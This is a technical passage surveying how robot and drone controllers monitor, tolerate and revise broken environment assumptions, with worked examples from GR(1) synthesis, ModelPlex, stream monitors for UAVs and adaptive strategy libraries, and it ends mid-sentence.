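The method also depends on its model including everything that can happen. In the 2003 pseudocode, the loop reports success if every state in the belief state is a goal state. Suppose the model places the parcel in A or B, but someone has taken it home. The robot looks in A and then in B, and the second "no parcel" reading removes the last possible state. The belief state is now empty, so it contains no state outside the goal, and the loop, followed literally, reports success. Albore and Bertoli's monitor instead treats an empty belief state as a failed assumption and raises an alarm.

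## What do the written assumptions leave out on a real vehicle?

A temporal-logic formula can mention only the propositions its designer chose. On a real robot, software has to decide at every step which of them are true, and it can be wrong. When it is, the robot may fail at its task even though its records satisfy every formula.

The specification for the two-room robot has five propositions (A, D, B, "lean" and "open"), none of which covers wheel slip. Suppose the robot estimates its position by counting wheel turns, and its wheels spin in place on a wet floor in room A. The door is open, so the controller orders a move to D, then to B, and later back through D to A. The robot stays in room A the whole time, but the software counts the wheel turns and records each arrival. A monitor for the door assumptions raises no alarm, because in that record the robot visited both rooms and the door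 never closed on it.

Other parts of the machine can fail in similar ways. The "open" reading may come from a switch that changes as soon as the door leaves its frame, although the robot needs a gap of 70 centimetres to pass through. The proof also assumes that the robot enters the doorway in the same round that it reads the door. A real robot takes a few seconds, and the door can move in that time. Some of these failures eventually contradict a formula, for instance if the door closes on the robot, but others never do because the specification has no proposition for wheel slip or the width of the gap.

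### Three implications and one proof

Zudaire, Gorostiaga and colleagues (2021), in *Assumption Monitoring Using Runtime Verification for UAV Temporal Task Plan Executions*, study this problem on drones (UAV stands for unmanned aerial vehicle). The designer of a mission wants Aʷ → Gʷ: if the world is as the designer believes (Aʷ), the drone achieves its real goal (Gʷ). These statements involve continuous positions and angles, so the synthesis tool works on a discrete version, Aᵈ → Gᵈ. The controller achieves the real goal only if three implications hold:

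1. Aʷ → Aᵈ: if the world is as the designer believes, the assumptions in the specification are true.
2. Aᵈ → Gᵈ: if those assumptions are true, the controller achieves the discrete goal.
3. Gᵈ → Gʷ: achieving the discrete goal achieves the real one.

Synthesis proves only Aᵈ → Gᵈ. Zudaire and colleagues call the assumptions in the discrete model explicit. They call Aʷ and the other two implications implicit, because the model used for planning doesn't contain them.

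Zudaire and colleagues' main example is a drone that photographs an area to find a missing person. An explicit assumption is that when the drone requests a photograph in a region, the camera takes it before the drone leaves. An implicit assumption is that the photograph shows the whole region, which is true only if the drone is nearly level. If the drone is banking, the photograph misses part of the ground, but the controller still marks the region as searched. The rescuers may conclude that the person is not there. Zudaire and colleagues call this a silent mission failure. Even a plan that is safe in Albore and Bertoli's sense would not prevent it, because the planning model does not include the camera's angle.

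### What lies behind "visited"

The discrete goal of the search is that eventually either the sensor reports a person or the drone has visited every cell. Visiting every cell amounts to searching the whole area only if the sensor's range is large enough. Suppose the sensor detects anyone within a distance s of the drone, the drone passes within e of the centre of each cell, and every point of the area lies within d of some centre. A person is then at most d + e from the drone when it visits the nearest centre, so the sensor is certain to detect them only if d + e ≤ s.

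In Zudaire and colleagues' flights, the cells were 4 metres square, and the monitor required the drone to be within 1 metre of its target. A cell's corner is about 2.8 metres from its centre, so the camera has to cover everything within about 3.8 metres of the drone's position. The drone flew at 8.5 metres. At that height, a 3-degree tilt moves the centre of the picture about 45 centimetres on the ground, and a 20-degree tilt moves it about 3 metres.

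The discrete specification needs three explicit assumptions:

- After the command to go to a cell, the drone eventually arrives there.
- When the drone asks the sensor about a person, the answer comes before the drone reaches another cell.
- After the command to go to a cell, the drone does not arrive at any other cell first.

Eventual arrival is a liveness assumption, so a monitor needs a deadline or a prediction to check it. The other two are safety assumptions.

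### Monitors that compute with numbers

A monitor cannot check a tilt or a distance with true-or-false propositions alone, so Zudaire and colleagues use stream runtime verification, in which monitors can also compute with numbers, positions and other data. An input stream is a sequence of readings, one for each instant. An output stream is a sequence that the monitor computes from an equation, which may use present and past values of any stream. *Assumption Monitoring of Temporal Task Planning Using Stream Runtime Verification* (Gorostiaga, Zudaire and colleagues, 2022) explains Lola, the language they use for these equations, and includes longer versions of the monitors.

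The monitor for unexpected arrivals has an output stream called "going to". If there is a new command, the stream's value is the commanded destination. If there is no new command but the drone has just arrived somewhere, the stream becomes empty. Otherwise it keeps its previous value. The monitor raises an alarm if the drone arrives at a cell that differs from the previous value of "going to".

| Instant | Event | "Going to" | Result |
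|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | command: go to B | B | no arrival to check |
| 2 | none | B | no arrival to check |
| 3 | arrival at B | empty | expected |
| 4 | command: go to C | C | no arrival to check |
| 5 | arrival at A | empty | alarm: the drone was going to C |

Each row depends only on the new event and the previous row, so the monitor's memory use does not grow as it runs. For monitors like these, an analysis of the equations before the flight shows how much memory they will need.

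The monitor for photographs checks that the drone is close to its target and high enough, and that its roll and pitch (sideways and forward tilt) are both below 3 degrees. All four conditions must hold from the moment the drone requests a picture until the camera responds, because a cheap camera can take several seconds. The monitor also smooths some readings so that a single noisy value does not cause an alarm. Another monitor checks whether the drone has entered a no-fly zone and, if so, computes how far inside it is.

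An engineer has to write these conditions, and they can be wrong too. The simplified listing that Zudaire and colleagues print compares the roll with 0.0523 without taking its absolute value, so a steep bank with a negative roll angle would pass. Gorostiaga and colleagues take the absolute value, but their listing only requires the altitude to be above 0, whereas the earlier listing required more than 8 metres. The tool ensures that the monitor computes the equations as written, but it can't ensure that they correctly describe when a photograph covers its cell.

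### How a monitor can change the flight

In the search mission, the monitor only keeps a log, but rescuers can use it to see which photographs to distrust and search the cells they cover again.

In a patrol mission for a fixed-wing plane, the monitor predicts violations and tries to prevent them. It contains a simplified two-dimensional model of the plane and its autopilot's steering algorithm. It simulates the flight ahead in 0.05-second steps, starting from the current position, tilt and wind. A Kalman filter, which corrects an estimate with each new measurement, adjusts one parameter of the model during the flight. If the simulated plane passes too far from its target, the software requests a new path or orders the real plane to return to its launch point.

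The monitor also sets the plane's speed. The path planner assumes that the plane turns with a constant radius, which requires a constant ground speed, but wind changes that speed. The reference value is 21 metres per second. If the monitor predicts that the remaining 900 metres will take 50 seconds, the predicted average is 18 metres per second, which is 3 too slow. The published equations first raise the airspeed setting to 21 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.03 × 3 = 22.59 metres per second. If the shortfall continues, the last term accumulates and the setting rises further, up to 30.

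In another version of the patrol, the monitor sends its predictions to the discrete controller as three new events. The designer adds these events to the specification before synthesis, together with a required response to each:

- "Near miss" means that the plane will reach the target cell but pass far from its centre. The plane must try again immediately.
- "Go failed" means that it will miss the cell completely. The plane must skip the cell and continue to the next one.
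- "Abnormal drift" means that it will be too far from its intended location. The plane must abort the mission.

This adds new events to the specification's vocabulary. The original formulas had no term for wind, so the plan had no response to it. With the new events, the synthesis tool can prove that the controller responds to a predicted miss as the designer intended, though the proof still depends on the prediction being right.

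### What the flights and simulations showed

Only the search mission and its log came from a real drone, a small quadcopter carrying a Raspberry Pi Zero W. The drone's battery limited the mission to 116 cells. According to Zudaire and colleagues, the monitor never used more than 13.4 megabytes of memory, and it detected violated assumptions after the flight.

Both patrol missions ran in a simulator, over an area of more than 400 cells, each 50 by 50 metres, at a flight height of 100 metres. The experimenters gradually increased the wind. In the version where the monitor controls speed and path, changing the plane's speed was enough at first. On the second flight from A to B, the predicted error at arrival rose above 100 metres, and the software calculated new paths until it found one that led to B. After the second visit to C, the wind was too strong and the plane returned to its launch point.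 In the version with new events, the plane could not get from C to A against the wind. It skipped A as the specification required, reached B, and ended its attempt to reach C when the predicted path drifted too far.

Generating the controllers took a few minutes and generating the monitors took seconds. Memory use stayed practically constant during the simulated flights. Zudaire and colleagues also report constant time per event, but they give no individual timings. The experiments show that such monitors can run on very small computers and respond sensibly to a steadily rising wind, but don't measure how many violations the monitors miss or how often they raise false alarms.

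Work on larger aircraft supports the same conclusion. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) describes Lola-based monitors for a family of unmanned research aircraft. Among other things, these monitors can check in flight whether environment assumptions hold. In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2024) describe integrating stream monitors into Volocopter's electric aircraft. Their monitor recognises hazardous situations and system faults, so its development has to follow strict aviation standards. Dauer, Finkbeiner and Schirmer (2021) explain why in *Monitoring With Verified Guarantees*. A monitor that is responsible for starting emergency procedures becomes a critical component itself.

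### Deriving the monitor from a proof

A hand-written monitor covers only the assumptions that its author thought of. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead derives the monitor from a model that a theorem prover has verified. The model is a hybrid system, which combines a controller's separate decisions with the continuous physics between them. The guarantee still depends on how well the model describes the real vehicle. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that renaming a verified bouncing-ball file "car" makes no actual car safer.

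Their running example is a water tank that must never overflow. It holds up to m litres and currently contains x. At least every ε seconds, the controller measures x and chooses a flow f, which is positive when water runs in and negative when it runs out. The pipes carry at most 1 litre per second, and the controller must keep f between −1 and (m − x)/ε. The level can then rise by at most m − x before the next decision, so it cannot exceed m.

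A monitor could simply check whether the level is below m, but when that check fails, the tank has already overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer's monitor instead checks whether the model can explain how the system got from the previous reading to the current one. Their software derives this check in three steps:

1. Write the question as a formula: "at least one run of the model leads from the old values to the new ones".
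2. Let the theorem prover simplify the formula. It removes the loop, solves the differential equation for the water level and eliminates the quantifiers.
3. Collect the conditions that it cannot prove for all values. These contain only arithmetic on old and new readings, and together they form the monitor.

For the tank, with x⁺ and f⁺ for the new level and flow and t⁺ for the time since the last decision, the result is

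−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

Suppose m is 10 litres, ε is 4 seconds and the tank contains 8 litres. The controller may choose a flow of up to 0.5 litres per second. If it chooses 0.5, the level after 2 seconds should be 9 litres. A reading of 9.4 litres violates the monitor although the tank is not yet full, so there may still be time to act.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive readings satisfies the monitor, the system is safe at every reading. Each pair corresponds to a run of the model, and these runs join end to end into one longer run, which the original proof covers. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, describes the check as finishing the proof at runtime with concrete measurements.

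The check on the water level is called a model monitor. ModelPlex can also generate a controller monitor, which tests each command before it reaches the valves. Engineers can then use an unverified controller, because the system replaces any command the verified model doesn't permit. A prediction monitor tests whether the system will stay safe until the next decision even if the physics deviates somewhat from the model.

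Like the one-step check for GR(1) assumptions, the model monitor compares two consecutive moments. But it tests everything the model requires of that step, so it would also detect a leaking pipe that nobody had listed as a possible fault. The monitor ensures only that the tank doesn't overflow, whereas the search drone also has to finish its search.

### What the ModelPlex proof assumes

The theorem concerns the values that the monitor receives. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) summarises it in terms of "current sensor measurements and control choices". The monitor can't detect measurements that are wrong in a consistent way. Suppose the tank's level sensor always reads 0.4 litres too low. When the tank contains 8.4 litres, the sensor reads 8, and the controller sets a flow of 0.5 litres per second for 4 seconds. The sensor then reads 10, exactly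 as the model predicts, so the monitor raises no alarm, even though the actual total is 10.4 litres and the tank has overflowed.

Mitsch and Platzer deal with this by including the expected sensor error in the model. If the error is at most u, the controller must leave a margin of u below the top of the tank. With u = 0.5 and no other disturbance, the largest permitted flow in the example is (10 − 8 − 0.5)/4 = 0.375, and the tank ends up with 9.9 litres. They treat clock drift and imprecise valves similarly. The proof depends on these bounds, and a constant sensor error of 0.6 litres would again cause an undetected overflow.

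The system also changes between sensor readings. To guarantee safety during these gaps, Mitsch and Platzer assume that the checks are at most ε apart and that the real physics deviates from the model by no more than a stated amount. Without such a bound, the monitor detects deviations only when it takes a reading.

After an alarm, the original proof no longer applies to the current run, and the system switches to a fallback action such as draining the tank. Engineers have verified this action in advance, but only for a model. It is guaranteed to keep the system safe only if the deviation stays within the assumed bound and the alarm comes early enough. The prediction monitor is designed to ensure that the alarm is early enough. If it approved the previous step, a deviation within the bound cannot have made the system unsafe by the time the model monitor detects it. Without a bound, Mitsch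 and Platzer promise only the earliest possible "best-effort mitigation". For instance, if a jammed inlet valve caused the alarm, ordering that valve to close would achieve nothing.

Further proofs can remove the remaining assumptions about software. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extends the chain of proofs to the executable program and tests the result on ordinary robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical environment behaves as modeled, which verified monitors check during execution.

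### World models for AI systems

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose guarantees of this kind for AI systems in general. A verifier would show that an AI system satisfies a safety specification relative to a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. They expect the designers' assumptions to hold only part of the time, so they want the relevant parts of the model to be "auditable or monitorable at run time". In their example of a self-driving car, monitors check the assumptions about operating conditions, and if one fails, a backup system takes over with a smaller safety specification and weaker assumptions. They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. One reply is that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε per step,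 a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this bound is only about 37%, so a guarantee over a long period needs a very accurate model. Another reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. This is only partly true, since the planning model in the drone missions left out the camera angle.

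## What should a controller do while an assumption is broken?

Once an assumption has failed, a specification of the form "assumptions imply guarantees" permits any behaviour. Engineers who build safety-critical systems by hand usually ensure that some guarantees still hold after such a failure. Synthesized systems typically don't provide this, as Ehlers (2011) notes in *Generalized Rabin(1) Synthesis with Applications to Robust System Synthesis*. In *Specification-Centered Robustness*, Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues report that synthesis tools produced several systems that enter a "sulk state" the first time an assumption fails and never leave it.

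*Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of an arbiter that shares a resource between two clients. The arbiter must grant every request at the next step but never grant two at once, so the specification assumes that the clients never make requests at the same time. The specification allows an arbiter that refuses every later request after the clients break this assumption just once. It equally allows a more sensible arbiter that grants one of the two simultaneous requests, drops the other and carries on.

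### Recovering from a broken safety assumption

A system is robust in their sense if finitely many violations of the safety assumptions cause only finitely many violations of the safety guarantees. The arbiter fails this test because, after the clients violate an assumption once, it breaks a guarantee at every new request, even if they never violate an assumption again.

*Specification-Centered Robustness* also grades robust systems. A system is k-robust if its error count never exceeds k times the environment's, plus a constant. If both clients make requests at every step, a 2-robust arbiter in the paper grants one every other step, while a 1-robust arbiter grants one every step. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues prove that every robust system with finitely many states is k-robust for some k. *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann, 2022) similarly requires that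 guarantee violations be at most proportional to deviations from the assumptions.

RATSY, a tool for analysing requirements and synthesizing systems, turns robustness into a winning condition. In the ordinary GR(1) game, breaking a safety rule ends the contest. RATSY instead lets play continue and records the error:

1. It adds two Boolean variables. okᵉ is false whenever the environment breaks a safety assumption, and okˢ is false whenever the system breaks a safety guarantee.
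2. It requires □◇¬okˢ → □◇¬okᵉ. The system may make infinitely many errors only if the environment does too.
3. A counter x cycles through the liveness assumptions. It moves on when the current one comes true and reaches 0 after all of them have. A counter y does the same for the liveness guarantees, and the system must satisfy □◇(x = 0) → □◇(y = 0).
4. The tool looks for a strategy that satisfies both implications. This is a two-pair Streett game, and the strategy needs one extra bit of memory to record which implication to work on next.

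The liveness implication still applies after the environment makes a safety error, so one such error doesn't permit the system to stop working.

The price is a harder game and a larger circuit. Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues measured both on arbiters for different numbers of clients.

| Clients | Lines of code, ordinary | Lines of code, robust | Synthesis time, ordinary | Synthesis time, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
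| 2 | 85 | 501 | 0.04 s | 0.15 s |
| 5 | 324 | 5,614 | 0.18 s | 11 s |
| 10 | 1,072 | 90,215 | 0.8 s | 58 min |
| 15 | 2,215 | 6.2 million | 3.3 s | 7.3 h |

In simulation, the robust arbiters usually made at most one error before recovering from an environment error. This is better than the method guarantees, since its winning condition requires only that the errors eventually stop.

### A door that closes once on the robot

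In the two-room example, suppose the door closes at step 6 while the robot is in the doorway D. An ordinary controller then has no legal move, while a robust one must choose which guarantee to break. The specification in this example is badly written for making that choice.

If the robot stays in D, it breaks the rule against standing in a closed doorway. If it drives on to B, it breaks the rule that a closing door pins it in place. Either choice makes okˢ false once in RATSY's game, so the tool could return a controller that recovers by driving through a closed door. The rule about being pinned describes a physical limit, and the designer has to make such limits unbreakable before asking for a robust controller. Ordinary GR(1) synthesis doesn't need this distinction because its controllers never break a safety guarantee while the assumptions hold.

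The safety assumption, which requires an open door to stay open while the robot is in D, also needs rewording. If the door closes at step 6 and stays closed for 20 readings, the environment has broken the assumption once, but the pinned robot has broken its guarantee 20 times. If the door never reopens, one violation of the assumption leads to infinitely many violations of the guarantee, so no robust controller exists.

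We can replace the assumption with □(D → ○open), which requires the door to be open at the next step whenever the robot is in D. The two versions are equivalent until the first violation, because until then the robot is in D only when the door is open. Afterwards, each closed reading counts as another violation by the environment, and the two error counts match. A robot that waits in D until the door reopens and then drives to B is now 1-robust. If the door keeps opening after that, the robot must also resume its visits to both rooms.

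Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues have the user specify the penalty for each violation and the state from which the count continues. These choices add to the specification, and the resulting measure of robustness depends on the user getting them right.

An existing controller can sometimes recover without being resynthesized. In *Identifying and exploiting tolerance to unexpected jumps in synthesized strategies for GR(1)*, Dathathri, Livingston and Murray handle an unexpected observation by searching the controller for another state that fits it. The environment must be able to reach that state legally, and the robot must be able to enter it without breaking a safety guarantee. The controller then resets its memory and continues from there. The robot still meets its guarantees if the liveness assumptions hold, there are only finitely many unexpected observations, and such a state exists after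 each one.

This works if the robot leans on a closed door and the door opens anyway, because "in A with the door open" is an ordinary state of the controller. But if the door closes while the robot is in D, the search finds nothing and the algorithm exits, because no legal state has the robot in D with the door closed.

### Violations that keep coming back

RATSY's condition allows the system infinitely many errors if the environment makes infinitely many. If a door closes on the robot once a month forever, the condition therefore allows the robot to keep making errors forever, even though it has plenty of time to recover between incidents.

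*Rapid recovery for systems with scarce faults* (Huang, Peled and colleagues, 2012) defines a k-resilient system as one that can recover from up to k faults in quick succession, and can do so infinitely many times, as long as a short period without faults separates one burst from the next. In 2014, Ehlers and Topcu applied the idea to intermittent violations of GR(1) assumptions. *Shield Synthesis* (2015) summarises their k-resilience as tolerating bursts of up to k glitches. Its own method limits how long recovery may take, and uses a separate component attached to a finished design to correct the design's outputs when they would violate a critical property.

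Ehlers and Topcu modify the specification so that a standard GR(1) procedure finds the resilient controller, without needing a new kind of game. Tolerating more failures of one kind may mean tolerating fewer of another, so their method can also list all the Pareto-optimal controllers for the designer. A controller is Pareto-optimal if no other is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

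Even with k = 1, no controller in the door example can tolerate a door that closes on the robot, keep every safety guarantee and still visit both rooms. The designer can either suspend the doorway rule during a burst and require the robot to resume its rounds afterwards, or keep the rule and rely on the door never closing. If the doorway belongs to a lift, where a closing door might injure someone or damage the robot, the designer may prefer a robot that never goes in.

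### Counting failed properties instead of errors

Counting errors doesn't work for liveness, because no finite run violates a liveness assumption. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *Robustness in the Presence of Liveness* (2010), instead count how many liveness guarantees the system loses when a given number of liveness assumptions fail.

They illustrate this with five philosophers at a round table who share five chopsticks, one between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs two chopsticks to eat, so neighbours can't eat at the same time. The scheduler must let every hungry philosopher eat eventually and may not interrupt a meal. The assumption is that everyone who eats is eventually full. Suppose one philosopher eats forever:

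- A scheduler that serves one person at a time leaves the other four hungry.
- A scheduler that serves fixed pairs, and waits for both to finish, leaves three hungry.
- A scheduler that gives each free place to the next person who can use it leaves only the glutton's two neighbours hungry. The other two take turns.

All three meet the original specification. To single out the best one, the designer adds requirements such as "if at least four assumptions hold, at least three of the five philosophers who want to eat get to". The designer can impose several such requirements at once, because a scheduler that handles one glutton well may handle two badly. A later paper, *Synthesizing robust systems* (2014), combines this measure with recovery from safety violations.

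The count gives every guarantee equal weight, so a robot that can no longer reach its charging station scores the same as one that can no longer reach a cupboard. It also doesn't show who broke the assumption. In the two-room example, a robot that leans on the door forever scores the same as one that waits beside a jammed door, because in both cases one assumption fails and one guarantee survives.

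Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues reviewed ways to handle assumptions in 2014 and concluded that each missed at least one of their four goals. A controller should keep as many guarantees as it can. It should also leave the environment able to meet the assumptions made about it, as the non-conflicting controllers of Majumdar and colleagues do. Krishna and colleagues calculate that the obvious way of combining these two requirements takes time doubly exponential in the number of assumptions and guarantees. They instead propose finding out during execution which assumptions hold.

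### A strategy for every set of assumptions

With one door, the robot has nothing to gain from this. Waiting beside the door is the best strategy if the door keeps opening, and the robot loses nothing by waiting if the door has jammed. The difficulty appears when we add a third room, C. The doors to B and C are at opposite ends of room A, and the robot can get through a door only if it is waiting there when the door opens. It must keep visiting all three rooms, assuming that both doors keep opening.

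Against an adversary, the robot has to wait at one door until it opens, visit that room, and then wait at the other door. If it switched doors before getting through, the adversary could always open the one it had just left. But if B's door jams, a robot waiting there will wait forever and never visit C, although C's door opens every few minutes. Krishna and colleagues analyse a coin-matching game with the same structure.

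Their method prepares for every case in advance. For each subset of the assumptions, a library holds one strategy that achieves as many guarantees as possible when exactly those assumptions hold. The three-room robot needs four:

| Doors that keep opening | Strategy |
|---|---|
| B and C | wait at one door until through, then at the other |
| only B | always wait at B's door |
| only C | always wait at C's door |
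| neither | stay in A without blocking a door |

Every strategy must be graceful, which means that it always leaves the environment able to fulfil all the assumptions. The strategy must also never enter a state from which the original specification can no longer be met gracefully. Otherwise, a robot that wrongly concluded that a door would never open could reach a state where the door's opening no longer helps.

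The algorithm fills the library by trying sets of guarantees from largest to smallest and, for each, sets of assumptions from smallest to largest. For each pair, it solves an obliging game to check whether a graceful strategy achieves these guarantees under these assumptions. If one does, the algorithm stores it for each state where it works, both under these assumptions and under every larger set, since extra assumptions only make the task easier. The algorithm tries larger sets of guarantees first and never overwrites an entry, so each entry holds the strategy that achieves the most guarantees.

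This takes singly exponential time, much less than the obvious method. The library still doubles in size with each added assumption, so ten doors need 1,024 entries and twenty need more than a million.

### Estimating whether a door will keep opening

During execution, the robot has to work out which entry applies. A monitor can't refute □◇open, but it can keep a score w between 0 and 1 that reflects how the door has behaved so far. It starts with w = 1 and a decay rate α = α⁰, and updates them after each reading:

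- if the door is open, w ← 1 and α ← λα
- if it is closed, w ← (1 − α)w

α⁰ and λ are constants between 0 and 1. Each opening restores the score and slows its future decline, so it takes more closed readings to bring down the score of a door that has opened often. After j openings followed by n closed readings, the score is w = (1 − λʲα⁰)ⁿ.

The table uses the values from Krishna and colleagues' experiments, α⁰ = 0.5 and λ = 0.9.

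| Step | Door | α | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | 0.45 | 1 |
| 2 | closed | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3 | closed | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 4 | open | 0.41 | 1 |
| 5 | closed | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| 6 | closed | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 7 | open | 0.36 | 1 |
| 8 | closed | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 9 | closed | 0.36 | 0.40 |

The door behaves the same way throughout, but the lowest score in each cycle rises from 0.30 to 0.35 to 0.40. Once the door has opened 50 times, the score is still above 0.99 after two closed readings.

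Krishna and colleagues prove that w converges to 0 if the door opens only finitely often. If the door opens infinitely often and the gaps between openings never exceed some constant, w converges to 1. Unlike a deadline, the monitor can be set up without knowing that constant. They extend the result to gaps that grow slower than exponentially. This covers a door that is equally likely to be open or closed at each step, even though such a door eventually stays closed past any fixed deadline.

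Patience delays detection when a reliable door breaks. With these settings, if the door jams after 20 openings, the score falls below one half after 12 closed readings. If it jams after 50 openings, this takes 269 readings, and if it jams after 100, it takes about 52,000, or six days at one reading every ten seconds. The theorem still holds because it sets no limit on how long convergence may take.

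### Choosing a strategy at random

The robot turns the scores of individual doors into a probability for each library entry. For a non-empty set S of assumptions, it computes

s = (lowest score in S) − (highest score outside S, or γ if that is larger)

where γ = 1/ln(t + 3) at step t. The value s is high if every assumption in S looks likely to recur and no other does. For the empty set, the robot uses an additional monitor, which checks whether any assumption at all is true. If its score is u, then s is 1 − 2u, or 1 − γ if that is smaller. Each set gets the weight (1 + s)/(1 − s), and its probability is its share of the total weight.

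Suppose that at step 1,000 B's door has a score of 0.10, and C's door and the additional monitor each have a score of 0.95. Then γ is about 0.14.

| Doors that keep opening | s | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| only C | 0.81 | 9.27 | 89.8% |
| B and C | −0.04 | 0.91 | 8.9% |
| only B | −0.85 | 0.08 | 0.8% |
| neither | −0.90 | 0.05 | 0.5% |

At each step, the robot picks one strategy at random with these probabilities and makes that strategy's move. So it mostly waits at C's door but occasionally starts towards B's.

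A robot could also manage without randomness by waiting one step at B's door, two at C's, three at B's and so on. The waits would eventually be long enough for any door that opens at bounded intervals. This satisfies the LTL formula, but the robot waits longer and longer at a jammed door, so its visits become rarer. With random mixing, the probability of the right strategy tends to 1.

The term γ prevents the robot from settling on one strategy too early. It shrinks slowly enough that each strategy has some probability of being used for several steps in a row, so the robot can observe how the environment responds. The proof depends on this because the robot's choices affect how often it sees the assumptions come true, and those observations affect its later choices.

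### What the environment must not do

The convergence theorem replaces the adversary with an environment that meets two conditions:

- Which assumptions recur forever does not depend on the robot's strategy, as long as that strategy is graceful.
- Against any fixed graceful strategy, each recurring assumption comes true at bounded intervals. The bound may differ from one strategy to another, and the robot doesn't know it.

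Under these conditions, with probability one, the scores converge to 1 for the assumptions that recur and to 0 for the others, so the robot's choices converge to the library strategy for exactly the recurring set. Krishna and colleagues call the result terminally gracefully robust. This means that the robot meets the original specification, always leaves the environment able to fulfil its assumptions, and uses a strategy that no other graceful strategy beats in the part of the game where play finally settles. The guarantee is "terminal" because it does not cover early mistakes. If the robot drives through a one-way door while its strategy still relies on every assumption, and it can reach fewer rooms from the other side, the theorem guarantees only the best result achievable there.

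These conditions are also assumptions about the environment, and no finite run can refute them. The first can fail even if nobody is hostile. Suppose people wait for the robot to move away from a door before they open it. While the robot stands at B's door, only C's opens. B's score falls, the robot moves to C's door, and then only B's opens. Both doors open infinitely often, but the robot may never get through either. If it never does, it violates the original specification, which the stubborn robot that waits at one door would have met. Krishna and colleagues show that, in the coin-matching game, a strategy that keeps changing sides loses to an opponent who responds this way. The adaptive robot copes better with a jammed door, but it is no longer guaranteed to meet the original specification in every possible environment.

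The second condition fails if, for example, each gap between openings is twice as long as the last. The door still opens infinitely often, but its score falls close to 0 near the end of each long gap and jumps back to 1 at each opening, so it never converges. The robot may be at the other end of the room whenever the door opens.

### How well the prototype works

Krishna and colleagues built a prototype called Grace and compared it with their own implementation of the older approach, which combines the counting requirements with obliging games. The 12 test problems have two or three assumptions, two or three guarantees and at most 54 states. Grace solved all of them and was faster on eight, though it was usually slower on the smallest problems. It took 46 minutes on the hardest problem, a scheduler with three assumptions and three guarantees, which is a long time for a game of this size.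 The older approach ran out of time on that problem after an hour. These times exclude translating the formulas into automata.

They also simulated environments that behave arbitrarily at first and then consistently fulfil a fixed set of assumptions. On average over 100 runs, the probability of the right strategy took 72 to 274 steps to rise above 99% and stay there, depending on the problem.

The published formulas cannot produce those figures. At step 274, no set's weight can exceed 2/γ, or about 11.2, and some other set always has a weight of at least 0.69. The probability of the right strategy could not have exceeded about 94% by then, and reaching 99% would take more than 10²⁰ steps. The prototype presumably computes its weights differently. This doesn't affect the theorem, which concerns only the limit, but it means the step counts don't show how fast the published algorithm converges.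 Krishna and colleagues describe the theory as their main contribution and the experiments as a check that it is not vacuous.

The method also adapts only to broken liveness assumptions. The game graph encodes the safety assumptions as limits on the environment's moves, and the library has strategies only for positions in that graph. If the door closes on the robot in the doorway, the graph doesn't contain the resulting position, so none of the stored strategies has a move for it.

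## How does a robot revise a broken assumption and finish its task?

Robust and adaptive controllers cope with a broken assumption but leave it in the specification. A robot can also relax the assumption, rewriting it to permit what has just happened, and then synthesize a new controller from its current state. A relaxed assumption allows the environment to do more, so the new specification may be unrealizable. The robot then needs something new, such as another assumption, another skill or help from a second robot.

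Suppose the designer of the two-room robot had chosen another mined assumption instead of □◇open, namely that a closed door opens at the next step, □(¬open → ○open). Suppose also that the robot cannot lean on the door. While waiting in A, it reads "closed" twice in a row. The assumption is now false, but the robot has broken no rule and still has to visit B.

### Asking a person for another assumption

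Wong and colleagues deal with violations partly in advance, by building recovery transitions into the controller. By contrast, Dathathri and colleagues' method searches for a state to continue from only after an unexpected reading. Meng and Kress-Gazit note that the built-in recovery transitions cover temporary violations, and only where a suitable strategy exists.

For lasting violations, Wong and colleagues revise the assumptions themselves. A user may not know what to assume about a new building, so their process starts with a set of candidate assumptions and updates it whenever the robot observes a violation. The update looks only at the environment's readings. In the door example, it adds "closed, then closed again" as a permitted alternative:

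□((¬open → ○open) ∨ (¬open ∧ ○¬open))

This formula is true whatever the door does, so the assumption no longer restricts its behavior. The door may now stay closed forever, which makes the specification unrealizable.

At this point the method relies on the user. *INPROVF* explains that an analysis of why the specification is unrealizable guides the user in adding a liveness assumption. Here □◇open would be enough, and the robot would keep waiting beside the door. The user may know something the robot can't observe, such as that a cleaner has locked the door for ten minutes. But if the user is wrong and the door has jammed, no monitor will ever report that the new assumption has failed, whereas a single reading could refute the old one.

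### Relaxing the assumption to admit one step

Meng and Kress-Gazit want the robot to recover without a user. In their example of the obstacle that enters the aisle from the walkway, the robot is still in the assembly area, and its only skill for reaching the loading area, move₁, goes through the aisle. Under Wong and colleagues' method, the user would promise that the obstacle is out of the aisle again and again, and the robot would wait. Meng and Kress-Gazit's robot instead looks for a way through the walkway, which is now free. Their software works as follows:

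1. Before the robot starts, a parser turns each safety assumption into a syntax tree, and a compiler turns the tree into a constraint for Z3, a program that determines whether a formula can be true.
2. During execution, Z3 carries out the one-step check by testing whether each constraint can be true for the observed step.
3. The software replaces each violated assumption □ψ with □(ψ ∨ r), where r describes the observed step.
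4. It makes the current observation the new initial assumption and moves the goal that the robot was pursuing to the front of the list, so that the robot resumes where it stopped.
5. It runs slugs on the new specification. If a strategy exists, the robot follows it. If not, the software searches for new skills.

The specification assumed that an obstacle in the walkway stays there. After the violation, this becomes

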